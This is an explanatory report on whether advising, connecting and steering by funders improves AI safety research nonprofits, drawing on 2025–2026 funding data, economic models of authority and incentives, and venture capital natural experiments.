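# Does hands-on funder involvement improve the output of AI safety research organizations?

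## What hands-on funding means and who funds AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems under human control and limit the harm they could do through accident or misuse. Some of this research happens inside AI companies, universities and government institutes. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits that depend on grants from philanthropists. Many of these nonprofits are small and only a few years old.

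AI safety grantmakers often do more than give money. They also comment on research plans, look for board members and persuade researchers to found new organizations. A hands-on funder gives money and also regularly advises the organizations it supports, introduces them to people or directs them. It is unclear whether this involvement improves the organizations' research. No controlled study appears to have tested it, so most of the useful evidence comes from venture capital, trials of business advice, government research agencies and foundations in other fields.

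### Mentoring, connecting and steering

Mentoring is advice on strategy, management or research that the recipient is free to ignore. For example, a grantmaker is mentoring when they read a lab director's draft plan and say that one project looks much stronger than the other.

Connecting means introducing a recipient to staff, board members, collaborators or other funders. Alex Lawsen works at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, he described doing a "decent amount of targeted headhunting, especially for board roles."

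Steering means influencing what a recipient works on, through specified topics, conditions, milestones or board seats. A call for proposals on a set topic is a mild and common form. For example, Astralis Foundation's 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers around $10 million only for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make the AI transition safe.

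Mentoring is harder to distinguish from steering than the definitions suggest. The adviser often has a say in whether the grant continues, so some of what funders regard as friendly advice works as an instruction. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion that the grantmaker hardly cares about. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that a badly worded email from a funder can affect the recipient more than its writer intended.

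The most hands-off form of funding is an unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, with no contact after the money arrives. A slightly more involved funder schedules check-ins, which in AI safety can happen once a year or every other week, according to 80,000 Hours. A more hands-on funder gives regular advice and introductions. The next level of involvement is to restrict a grant to one project, or to make its second half depend on reaching a milestone. In active grantmaking, which is more hands-on still, the funder thinks up the project and recruits somebody to run it. The most involved funders hold a board seat, with a vote on the budget and on who leads the organization.

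The scale is convenient, but it doesn't separate contact from control. A funder can strongly influence what grantees work on without ever meeting them, by publishing a narrow list of topics. Another can talk to its grantees every two weeks and still let them set their own agenda.

Homogenization and dependence are two possible problems with funding. Homogenization means that organizations become more alike in their questions, methods or assumptions. Dependence means that losing one funder would close an organization or force it to change its work. A generous funder that never interferes can create dependence just as easily as a meddlesome one.

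### Selection and treatment

Suppose 100 research organizations all have enough money to operate, and 20 of them get it from a hands-on funder. Forty of the 100 have strong teams, which succeed 60% of the time, and the other 60 have weak teams, which succeed 20% of the time. The funder is a good judge of people and backs only strong teams, so 12 of its 20 grantees succeed. Among the other 80 organizations, the 20 strong teams produce 12 successes and the 60 weak teams produce another 12, for a total of 24. The funder's grantees succeed twice as often as the other organizations (60% against 30%) because it chose strong teams, even though its advice had no effect.

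That gap is a selection effect: the part of a funder's apparent success that comes from choosing recipients who would have done well anyway. The treatment effect is the change in a recipient's results caused by the funder's involvement. If advice had raised the grantees' success rate from 60% to 70%, the gap would have been 40 percentage points, and it would split like this:

(70 − 30) = (70 − 60) + (60 − 30)

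The first bracket on the right is the treatment effect, and the second is the selection effect. Nobody can observe the 60 in the middle, which is the success rate the same grantees would have had without the involvement. Confusing the two effects can also hide harm. If the funder's involvement had cut its grantees' success rate to 50%, they would still have beaten the rest by 20 points, and the funder would have had reason to think its methods worked.

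Picking well is valuable in itself, of course. It just doesn't justify the hours a funder spends with grantees afterwards.

Comparing a funder's closely supported grantees with its neglected ones doesn't show whether involvement helps either, because funders choose which grantees to support closely. Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of Coefficient's managing directors, describes renewing grants with a special focus on scaling up the best performers, which would make involvement look better than it is. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to ask whether an applicant would need close supervision, and involvement would look worse than it is if the weakest teams received the most supervision.

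Researchers have a few ways round this:

- A randomized trial assigns involvement by lottery, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance.
- A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a new airline route, that changes involvement for reasons unrelated to the recipient's prospects.
- A comparison around an admission cutoff sets applicants who barely got into a program beside those who barely missed, on the assumption that they were nearly equal to begin with.

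AI safety is a small field for testing whether hands-on funding helps. A trial would need about 350 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders' grants, lists 232 grants from Coefficient in all of 2025.

### What counts as output

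All of this assumes that somebody can tell success from failure. Companies can judge much of this by revenue, because customers spend their own money, can stop at any time, and revenue means roughly the same thing from one firm to the next. Safety research has no equivalent measure. In guidance for prospective founders of AI safety organizations, Coefficient Giving warns that nonprofits lack rising revenue to show whether something is working, that even a for-profit's revenue won't necessarily track the impact that matters, and that the outcome they want, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure."

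Papers are the easiest substitute to count, but a lab can publish steadily on a problem that turns out not to matter, or raise its count by splitting one finding into several articles.

Adopted methods are closer to what funders want. If an AI company builds an outside group's technique into its safety procedures, people with something to lose have judged it useful. But adoption can take years, and companies don't always disclose what they use. They may also prefer inexpensive methods to the ones that work best.

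Success could also be measured by the people an organization trains. The research training program MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, and Hazell cites this figure as evidence of what early grants can achieve. But MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and those it accepts might well have entered the field anyway, so selection complicates this measure too.

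Policy use is hard to attribute to any one organization because many groups contribute to it. For example, 80,000 Hours lists the campaign that stopped a moratorium on US state-level AI laws among the field's most influential grant-supported work, but dividing credit among the groups involved would be guesswork. Influence can also backfire, and some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash.

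The remaining measure is survival, which anyone can check. But a nonprofit survives as long as its funders renew their grants, so when the hands-on funder is also the main source of money, survival largely reflects that funder's opinion of the organizations it helps. Closing also isn't necessarily a failure, since an organization may close because it has answered its research question.

Funders know about these difficulties. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors make grants together, tells them that very few reliable proxies separate high-quality grants from low-quality ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. Coefficient wants each dollar of its global health and wellbeing grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year, but 80,000 Hours notes that Coefficient does not apply this multiplier to AI safety. AI safety grantmakers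 mostly rely on heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. A funder's report that its involvement helped is therefore usually based on the judgment of the people who were involved.

### The money

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up institutions), and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that all AI safety donors together gave around $9 million in 2017.

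Other figures for 2025 are higher. 80,000 Hours gives "over $400 million," which Coefficient shared with it privately, and describes the scope only as AI safety work. Manifund gets $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324.3 million from a fund for navigating transformative AI and $85.0 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. The figures most likely differ because they are based on different definitions of the field. For instance, Coefficient's description of its $351 million does not mention AI governance and policy, which it also funds. Manifund also found that the public lists omit some very large grants.

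Manifund's estimates for the main funders are below. The staff column counts people, or fractions of people, whose work supports AI safety grantmaking.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 |
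| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 1 |

The rows overlap a little because some of these funders give through one another. Several of the 2026 figures are also imprecise. For example, Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare.

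The funders work in quite different ways. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, plans grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models, but it had published no list of recipients by November 1, 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, finds most of its grantees through its own research and does not reply to most proposals. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, chiefly for work in Europe and Asia, and takes unsolicited requests only through its open calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Moskovitz joined in 2026. Lightcone Commons also relies on part-time evaluators, and its donors make the final decisions about their own money.

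Among the smaller funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee and specializes in filling urgent gaps quickly. Schmidt Sciences supports academic researchers through calls for proposals. BlueDot Impact, originally a training organization, makes small, fast grants, mostly to individuals, and offers to introduce recipients of its larger seed grants to bigger funders. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is hands-on by its own description, offering strategic, operational and network support alongside its money. Manifund hosts public proposals and lets individual "regrantors" make independent funding decisions. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, backs individuals and early-stage projects, typically with $10,000 to $150,000.

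### The people who make the grants

Hands-on involvement takes time, and few grantmakers work on AI safety. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 counting program leaders, advisers and people in adjacent roles. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The bottom of the range now looks too low, because by November Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams alone. Still, if funders grant $1 billion a year, 30 to 60 grantmakers would each be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million.

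Hazell divides a grantmaker's job into passive grantmaking, active grantmaking and everything else. Passive grantmaking means judging the applications that arrive, but the grantmaker can also ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, attach milestones to its second half, suggest a hire or press the applicant to be more ambitious. Active grantmaking can mean writing a plan for an organization that doesn't exist yet and pitching it to possible founders, designing a new funding program, or persuading an existing grantee to open a new workstream. Everything else includes advising grantees, making introductions, referring job candidates, writing strategy memos, hiring colleagues and dealing with other funders. Hazell guesses that this last category took up a third of the working time, and adds that other grantmakers' experience may differ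 a lot.

By the definitions above, most of the steering in this account happens before the grant, when funders shape proposals and create projects. Mentoring and connecting mostly share the final third with internal work. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety at Coefficient, as saying he spends most of his time bringing in better proposals, partly by writing calls for proposals and pitching research agendas to promising researchers. Hazell and Muehlhauser were both writing to attract people into grantmaking, which gave them a reason to stress its more creative side, but Coefficient does seem to be moving toward this kind of work. Muehlhauser reports that its AI teams have shifted toward identifying gaps and headhunting founders to fill them, even though this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and that they closed a call for proposals to make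 room for it.

Ongoing advice has to fit into the remaining time. Lawsen described grantmaking as a view into the inner workings of ten organizations at once. If a grantmaker with ten grantees and a 40-hour week spent all of Hazell's final third on them and wrote no memos, each grantee would get about 80 minutes a week.

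## Why involvement could help or harm: the economic theory

A funder often knows things that a grantee doesn't. One that supports ten organizations has watched ten attempts to hire a research lead, and can easily share what it learned with a founder who is hiring one for the first time. When a new lab needs a board chair or a second donor, it may have nobody to ask, but a funder with more contacts may be able to find one with a single email.

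A funder might also catch a failing plan early. A research nonprofit has no sales figures to show that a project is failing, so it can continue with one until its grant comes up for renewal. An outsider who reviews the work every month, and has no personal pride in it, could save most of a year's salaries.

This case for involvement is reasonable, but help can also change how hard people work and what they are willing to try. Economists have studied these side effects mostly in companies, so their models need some adapting before they apply to grants.

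### When both sides have to make an effort

Suppose a start-up needs work from both its founder and its investor. No contract can specify how hard either should think, so each works only as hard as their own share of the proceeds justifies. Economists call this double-sided moral hazard.

For example, suppose success is worth $4 million. The founder can add x to the chance of success at a personal cost of $5 million times x², and the investor can add y on the same terms. A founder who owns the whole firm and works alone chooses x = 0.4 and gains $0.8 million on average. If the founder gives the investor half the firm, each adds 0.2. The chance of success is still 40%, but the effort costs less in total because two people share it, and each gains $0.6 million on average.

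The founder would therefore lose $0.2 million by giving away half the firm. If the investor pays between $0.2 million and $0.6 million for that half, both gain. *Financing and Advising* (Casamatta, 2003) similarly shows that when effort is more burdensome for an adviser than for the founder, the founder won't hire the adviser unless the adviser also invests. This helps explain why venture capitalists combine advice with investment.

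The investor's stake weakens the founder's motive, though. If each had worked as though they owned the whole firm, the chance of success would have been 80%. Renucci (2015), in *Optimal Relationships with Value-Enhancing Investors*, considers founders tempted by private benefits, such as research that brings scientific recognition instead of profit. Sharing the profits strengthens this temptation, but a supportive investor can also discipline founders, because they risk losing valuable help.

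Grants come without equity. This helps in one way, because a funder and a researcher who both want to avoid a catastrophe can each value the whole result without giving up a share. But a grantmaker is usually a salaried employee who earns nothing extra if a grantee's method turns out to matter, and it may take years to find out whether it did. The grantmaker therefore lacks the financial motive that makes a venture capitalist's advice worth having, and has to rely on conscientiousness instead.

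### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). A boss who has the right to decide but knows little about the options will approve whatever a subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has the real authority. A funder who can veto every project but has only ten minutes to read about each one is in much the same position.

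In a simple version of their model, the funder learns which project is best with probability E and then overrides the researcher. Otherwise, the researcher chooses. The researcher finds a project with probability e, through effort that lowers their payoff by e²/2, and gains 1 from carrying it out. The search only matters if the funder has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so the researcher picks the e that maximizes (1 − E)·e − e²/2, which is e = 1 − E.

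The best project is worth 1 to the funder, and a is the chance that the researcher's choice also suits the funder. The funder's expected value is:

E + (1 − E)·e·a

This formula makes oversight free, and the funder never overrides by mistake.

| Funder's knowledge (E) | Researcher's effort (e) | Value if a = 0.9 | Value if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.776 | 0.520 |
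| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.744 | 0.680 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

With a = 0.9, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the value from 0.776 to 0.744. The funder picks the best project three times as often, but the researcher searches half as hard, and the value from the researcher's choices falls from 0.576 to 0.144. With a = 0.5, the same change raises the value from 0.52 to 0.68, because the researcher's choices are worth less to the funder. So even free and accurate oversight can leave a funder worse off when the funder's and researcher's aims already agree.

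A funder that trusts its grantees does worst when it knows a moderate amount. At a = 0.9, the funder must know the best project about 89% of the time to do better than it would by staying away. At a = 0.6, a third of the time is enough, and at 0.5 or below any extra knowledge helps. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect bosses to keep control of activities they know very well from experience and to delegate innovative ones.

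This example favors the hands-off funder in two ways. It assumes that a researcher left alone always finds a project, which real researchers don't. It also gives the funder no benefit from the effort a researcher saves by declining work that will probably go to waste. If the researcher spent that time on another useful project, the loss from the funder's involvement could disappear.

The argument also applies only to choices whose merits nobody knows beforehand. If everyone knows what bad behavior looks like, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes people behave better. A funder can therefore audit a grantee's accounts without discouraging its research.

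A funder with the power to override grantees may also hear less from them. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information, because a well-informed boss overrules more often. An independent agent doesn't have this reason to withhold information. This is a problem for the case for involvement, which relies on grantees telling funders what is going wrong.

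A funder could promise not to interfere, but it would be tempted to break the promise whenever it thought it knew better. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They also find that a firm should give a boss more subordinates than would otherwise be profitable, because a boss with no spare time can't stifle their initiative. AI safety grantmakers have little time for each grantee, so they may have committed themselves to not interfering without intending to.

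Having several funders can have a similar effect. If they all want the same thing, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others, which usually gives the researcher more freedom. If they disagree, they may block one another's preferred projects, or the researcher may play them off against each other.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that bosses have less need to intervene when they can measure results and pay for them. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design. By the same reasoning, AI safety funders would tend to be hands-on because they can't measure output well, but this isn't evidence that their involvement improves it.

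### Tolerance for early failure

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the researcher decides how hard to search. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studies whether an agent will try a new method or stick with a conventional one. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can shirk, use the conventional method with a known chance of success, or explore a new method whose chance is unknown.

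Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 40%. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice can expect one success. A researcher who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the old one can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes. Trying the new method is slightly better over two attempts, even though the first attempt fails 60% of the time. Its advantage would be larger over a longer career, or if other researchers could copy a method that worked.

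A funder that judges grantees on their early results would push them toward the conventional method. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Under such a contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

The threat of ending the contract can increase or reduce exploration, because it discourages shirking but also makes the conventional method more attractive. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success encouraged innovation, and a study of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports the same conclusion.

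Manso finds that exploration requires both timely feedback on performance and a long-term commitment, so the theory doesn't imply that funders should send money and stay away. That finding would favor a funder who often talks to researchers about what their results mean but doesn't cut them off after a bad year. Making the second half of a grant depend on a milestone fits less well, unless a clear negative result also counts as reaching the milestone.

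### The hidden costs of control

In both models, people respond to control by calculating what they stand to gain. Real people may also resent it. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), an agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up for a principal, who got two points for each one. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so the principal would always do better by imposing a minimum on such an agent.

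Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free, and the lowest minimum reduced giving the most. With a minimum of 5, they gave an average of 25.1 points when left free and 12.2 when the minimum was imposed. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were 26.7 and 25.4, because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill.

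Later experiments found weaker effects. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025; first appeared in 2012) reports four repetitions of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in all. Some people again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

The reaction also depends on who is being controlled. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, ran an extended version of the game online with 721 working Germans. West Germans reacted against control more than East Germans did, although the two groups made similar efforts when not controlled. The gap was significant only among people born before 1980, who had lived in East or West Germany under separate regimes. In this older group, a larger share of West Germans reacted against control,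 but those who did cut their effort by about as much as the East Germans who did.

So people do resent control, but their resentment varies too much for a funder to assume that any given condition will backfire. Giving up points for an anonymous partner is also very different from running a research program, which most people do for their own reasons. The closest parallel to these minimums in grantmaking is probably a required number of papers or reports.

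### What this predicts for mentoring, connecting and steering

Mentoring should work better on how to carry out a project than on which project to choose. Advice on hiring or management adds to the researcher's own work, as in the models of joint effort. Advice on research direction can replace the researcher's own search, even if the researcher is free to ignore it. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the researcher has the final say, with the same numbers as before, a funder's suggestions do more good than silence only if the probability that the funder knows the best project (E) is greater than the probability that the researcher's own choice suits the funder (a). A researcher who trusts the funder completely will rely on its suggestions and search no harder than one whom the funder can overrule.

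Connecting has the fewest drawbacks in theory. An introduction gives a researcher access to someone they might not have found, without influencing their choice of project. A poor introduction wastes a meeting. The exception is when the funder recommends a board member who then represents the funder's views, which is closer to steering.

Steering by a funder should help when the researcher's aims differ from the funder's or when the funder knows the subject very well. It should do the most harm to trusted researchers doing exploratory work. Timing also matters. Announcing a topic in a call for proposals wastes little effort because applicants know the limits before they start, but overriding a project halfway through leads researchers to expect that their next search may be wasted too.

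Grantees may accept steering even when it doesn't help them. *Support and Interference*, a model of venture financing, treats advice as effort that makes success more likely and monitoring as control over which project is chosen. Founders like the advice and dislike the monitoring, but those with very little money can get financing only if they accept intense monitoring. A nonprofit with one possible funder is in a similar position, so if it agrees to a condition, that is weak evidence that the condition improves its research.

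Cestone (2013) concludes that when a start-up needs a lot of advice, and the investor therefore needs a large financial stake, the founder should keep control to prevent undue interference. AI safety grantmakers often advise organizations and also have control over them, which this arrangement would avoid.

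## Natural experiments in venture capital

Economic theory gives reasons why funder involvement could help or harm, so only evidence can settle which effect is larger. Much of the best evidence comes from venture capital. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and often stay closely involved by sitting on boards, advising founders, helping to hire executives and bringing in other investors. The companies they back tend to do better than others, but some of that gap may arise because venture capitalists choose companies that would have done better anyway.

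Researchers have tried to isolate the treatment effect by studying events that changed investors' involvement in companies they had already chosen. These events include new flights, deaths, changes in state law and wildfire smoke.

### New airline routes

From 1986 to 1994, Flagship Ventures, an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City. At first, the fastest way to fly between the two cities was through Chicago. In 1988 Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston to Salt Lake City, which made it much easier for Flagship's partners to visit. It's very unlikely that Delta added the flight because of anything happening at Anesta.

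*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studies new airline routes that shortened investors' trips to their companies in the United States between 1977 and 2006. The data cover 22,986 companies and 3,158 lead investors. A lead investor is usually the one most involved with a company, and the paper identifies it as the one that had invested the longest. For 1,131 pairs of investors and companies, a new route shortened the round trip by an average of 126 minutes, which can let an investor fly home the same day instead of staying overnight.

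The study compared the change in a company's results after its new route with the change over the same period at companies without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies, including how promising they looked when the investor chose them.

| Outcome | Effect of a new route | Average for companies that got one |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | +3.1% | 0.28 |
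| Citations per patent | +5.8% | 1.03 |
| Chance of going public in a given year | +1.0 percentage points | not reported |
| Chance of a successful exit in a given year | +1.4 percentage points | not reported |

An exit is a stock market listing or a sale of the company, either of which lets investors cash in their shares. Many of the companies sold have in fact failed, so Bernstein and colleagues counted only sales above $25 million as successes.

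The effect on patents is small in absolute terms. If a company's patents rose by 3.1% from 0.28 a year, it would take 115 companies with new routes to produce about one extra patent a year. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because the researchers added one to every patent count before taking logarithms (most companies file no patents in most years, and zero has no logarithm). If "patents plus one" rose by 3.1%, it would take only about 25 companies. The effect on exits is more substantial, since an extra 1.4 percentage points a year would add up to nearly 7 points over five years if it lasted.

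A local boom could produce the same pattern, because a thriving city attracts new flights and also has more successful companies. Bernstein and colleagues therefore controlled for yearly changes in both the company's and the investor's metropolitan areas. For example, a second Salt Lake City drug company, Systemed, had an investor in New York, which already had direct flights to Salt Lake City. If Systemed had also started patenting more around 1988, a local boom would explain Anesta's patents better than the Boston flight would.

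The evidence also suggests that the improvements didn't come from investors lobbying for flights to their most promising companies. The improvements didn't begin before the routes opened, and most took 12 to 24 months to appear. They were also at least as large for routes that came from airline mergers or new hubs, which no start-up investor could have arranged. In another test, the researchers replaced each company's real investor with a random one in San Francisco, San Jose, Boston or New York. New routes to these unconnected investors brought no improvement, so easier access to a major technology center doesn't explain the results.

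The researchers then looked at new routes to a company's other investors, who usually provide money but are less involved. These routes had no detectable effect on patents or citations, which suggests that the gains from lead investors' routes came from those investors' involvement. For exits, the estimate for other investors was 1.39 points, which was too imprecise to rule out zero but almost the same as the 1.35 for lead investors. The study is therefore better evidence that involvement increases patenting than that it leads to more exits.

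Nobody recorded how often the investors visited, so Bernstein and colleagues used a survey to check that direct flights lead to more visits. They contacted 2,109 alumni of Stanford, MIT and Dartmouth who had worked in venture capital, and 306 replied. Of these, 83% agreed that a new direct flight would make them visit a company more often, and 89% agreed that one would make it easier to visit when they were most useful. Investors may not like to admit that they neglect distant companies, so the researchers also asked about venture capitalists in general, and 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend with companies in person.

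The study measures the effect of easier travel rather than the effect of a given amount of advice. The typical investor in the survey visited each company six times a year. If a new route raised that to seven, the whole effect would come from one extra visit. If it raised that to nine, the same effect would be spread over three extra visits. Investors may also have stayed longer or timed their visits better. A single visit can include mentoring, connecting and steering, so the study can't show which of them helped.

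The study offers some evidence that involvement helps most when companies are at an early stage, where the effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large. But even successful involvement may not be worth its cost. By the researchers' rough calculation, the gains to investors probably weren't large enough to justify expensive ways of staying more involved, such as hiring more partners, before the new routes opened.

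### Deaths of investor directors

*Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists* (Ewens and Sosyura, 2023) comes closer to separating the different kinds of help. It examines what happened to start-ups when a venture capitalist on the board died. The paper is a working draft from June 2023, and there appears to be no later version.

They matched 11,599 venture capitalists who had served on start-up boards to Social Security death records, and found that 92 had died while on a board. Their main analysis covers 212 start-ups that lost a director this way, and excludes suicides because trouble at a start-up might have contributed to them. Most of these start-ups were fairly mature. On average, they had received their first venture capital about seven years earlier, had raised five rounds of funding and had four investors on the board.

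The investor's firm normally fills the empty seat, usually with another of its partners. The study therefore compares the original director with a replacement, rather than having an investor on the board with having none. Its results also include the effect of any disruption caused by the change.

| Outcome | Difference after a director's death | Average for all start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | +6.7 percentage points | 31% |
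| Going public or selling the company, among those that exited or failed | −9.6 percentage points | 63% |
| Raising a new round of funding in a given year | −7.6 percentage points | 43% |

In their introduction, Ewens and Sosyura describe the rise in failure as happening over three years, but in the analysis behind that claim they count failures at any time up to early 2023. New funding rounds fall by about 17%, but by only 4.7 points, or about 10%, when they control for differences between investor firms.

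Start-ups that did raise money after a death also grew their capital about 20% more slowly and attracted fewer new investors. They were almost 50% more likely to turn to debt or to less common types of investor, such as corporations and hedge funds.

By contrast, Ewens and Sosyura found no clear effect on the number of employees or on whether start-ups finished their products. They found a significant effect on changes of chief executive in one analysis and weaker evidence in another. Patent applications fell, but the fall wasn't always statistically significant.

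Losing a director hurt fundraising most, which suggests that directors matter more for their contacts and reputation than for their management advice. If they mattered mainly because they gave unusually good advice, losing one should have slowed hiring or delayed products. A new director can learn about the company and advise its managers, but can't inherit the friendships and trust a predecessor had built with other investors.

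However, this doesn't show that mentoring is useless. If the old and new directors gave equally good advice, a death would have no effect on the things that advice improves. It would also have no effect if both gave worthless advice.

The trouble with fundraising may also have come partly from losing an advocate inside the start-up's existing investor, rather than from losing introductions to new investors. The director who died had often chosen the start-up, and probably argued for it when their firm was deciding where to put more money. A colleague who takes over the seat may care less about it.

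The results for funding are more reliable than those for failure and exits. The rise in failure is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and it appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw data, 33% of start-ups failed whether or not they had lost a director, and those that had lost one went public more often (16% against 10%). The two groups differed in age, industry and board size, so some adjustment is necessary, but the result depends on the adjustments being right.

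Ewens and Sosyura also report that start-ups took about 18 months longer to exit if one of their directors had died. The deaths may not have caused all of this delay. A start-up that takes nine years to go public has three times as long to lose a director as one that takes three years, so slow start-ups would be overrepresented among those that lost one even if the deaths did no harm.

For funding, the researchers could follow the same start-ups before and after a death and compare them with others over the same years. After a death, start-ups were again less likely to raise money, raised less and took longer to raise it. The estimates for new investors and unusual sources of money were in the same direction as before but were no longer statistically significant. The evidence that a particular director helps a start-up raise money is therefore fairly good. It is plausible but less certain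 that directors do this through introductions.

### Visits measured from phones

Both of these studies had to infer involvement from events that probably changed it. *How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?* (Fu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, measures visits more directly, using 85 billion location signals from mobile phones near the offices of American investors and start-ups between January 2018 and January 2023.

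Fu assumed that a phone belonged to an investor's employee if it appeared within 200 meters of the investor's office on at least five working days a month, for at least two months. Fu counted a meeting whenever such a phone spent at least 30 minutes of a working day within 200 meters of a company the investor had backed. The average was 0.45 meetings a month for each pair of investor and company, or about five a year, close to the six in the earlier survey.

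The measure would count a long lunch next door to a start-up as a meeting, and it misses video calls. But Fu's main result stayed positive under 11 other definitions, and when Fu excluded start-ups that shared a building with another company.

In the phone data, a company's only investor visits a little more than once every two months. When a company has five investors, each visits slightly less often, but the company receives about two visits a month in total. So investors may leave some of the work to one another, as theory predicts, but not so much that the company gets less attention overall.

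To test whether visits cause better results, Fu used ease of travel, which changes how often investors visit for reasons unrelated to the investor or the company. Fu measured it by counting the unrelated people whose phones appeared near both the investor's and the company's offices in the same month, and included only phones seen on weekends and outside working hours to avoid counting business trips. For example, travel between San Francisco and Palo Alto fell sharply in August 2021, probably because of smoke from forest fires, and investors' visits fell too. Fu used this measure as an instrumental variable, meaning that it was used to predict visits, and then tested whether the predicted visits were followed by better results.

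In the main analysis, Fu compared each investor and company with the same pair in other months, and controlled for monthly conditions in both of their cities. The results concern benefits to the investor. According to Fu, if an investor has 10% more meetings with all its companies in a month:

- About one more start-up a month pitches to the investor over the next six months, compared with an average of 6.5.
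- The share of these start-ups that later become unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) rises by 0.27 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%.
- Founders' anonymous ratings of the investor rise by about 0.37 points on a ten-point scale.
- The share of unicorns among the investor's own new investments over the next 6 to 24 months rises by 0.29 percentage points.

These effects are surprisingly large for 10% more meetings, partly because Fu, like Bernstein and colleagues, added one to each count before taking logarithms. For a pair with the average number of meetings, the change Fu describes as 10% is an increase of about a third.

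Fu's explanation is that founders recommend helpful investors to other founders. Visits had a larger effect on later pitches when more of the start-ups that pitched were in the same state as the company visited, which supports this explanation. The effect also faded over two years, as it would if founders mostly talked about recent help.

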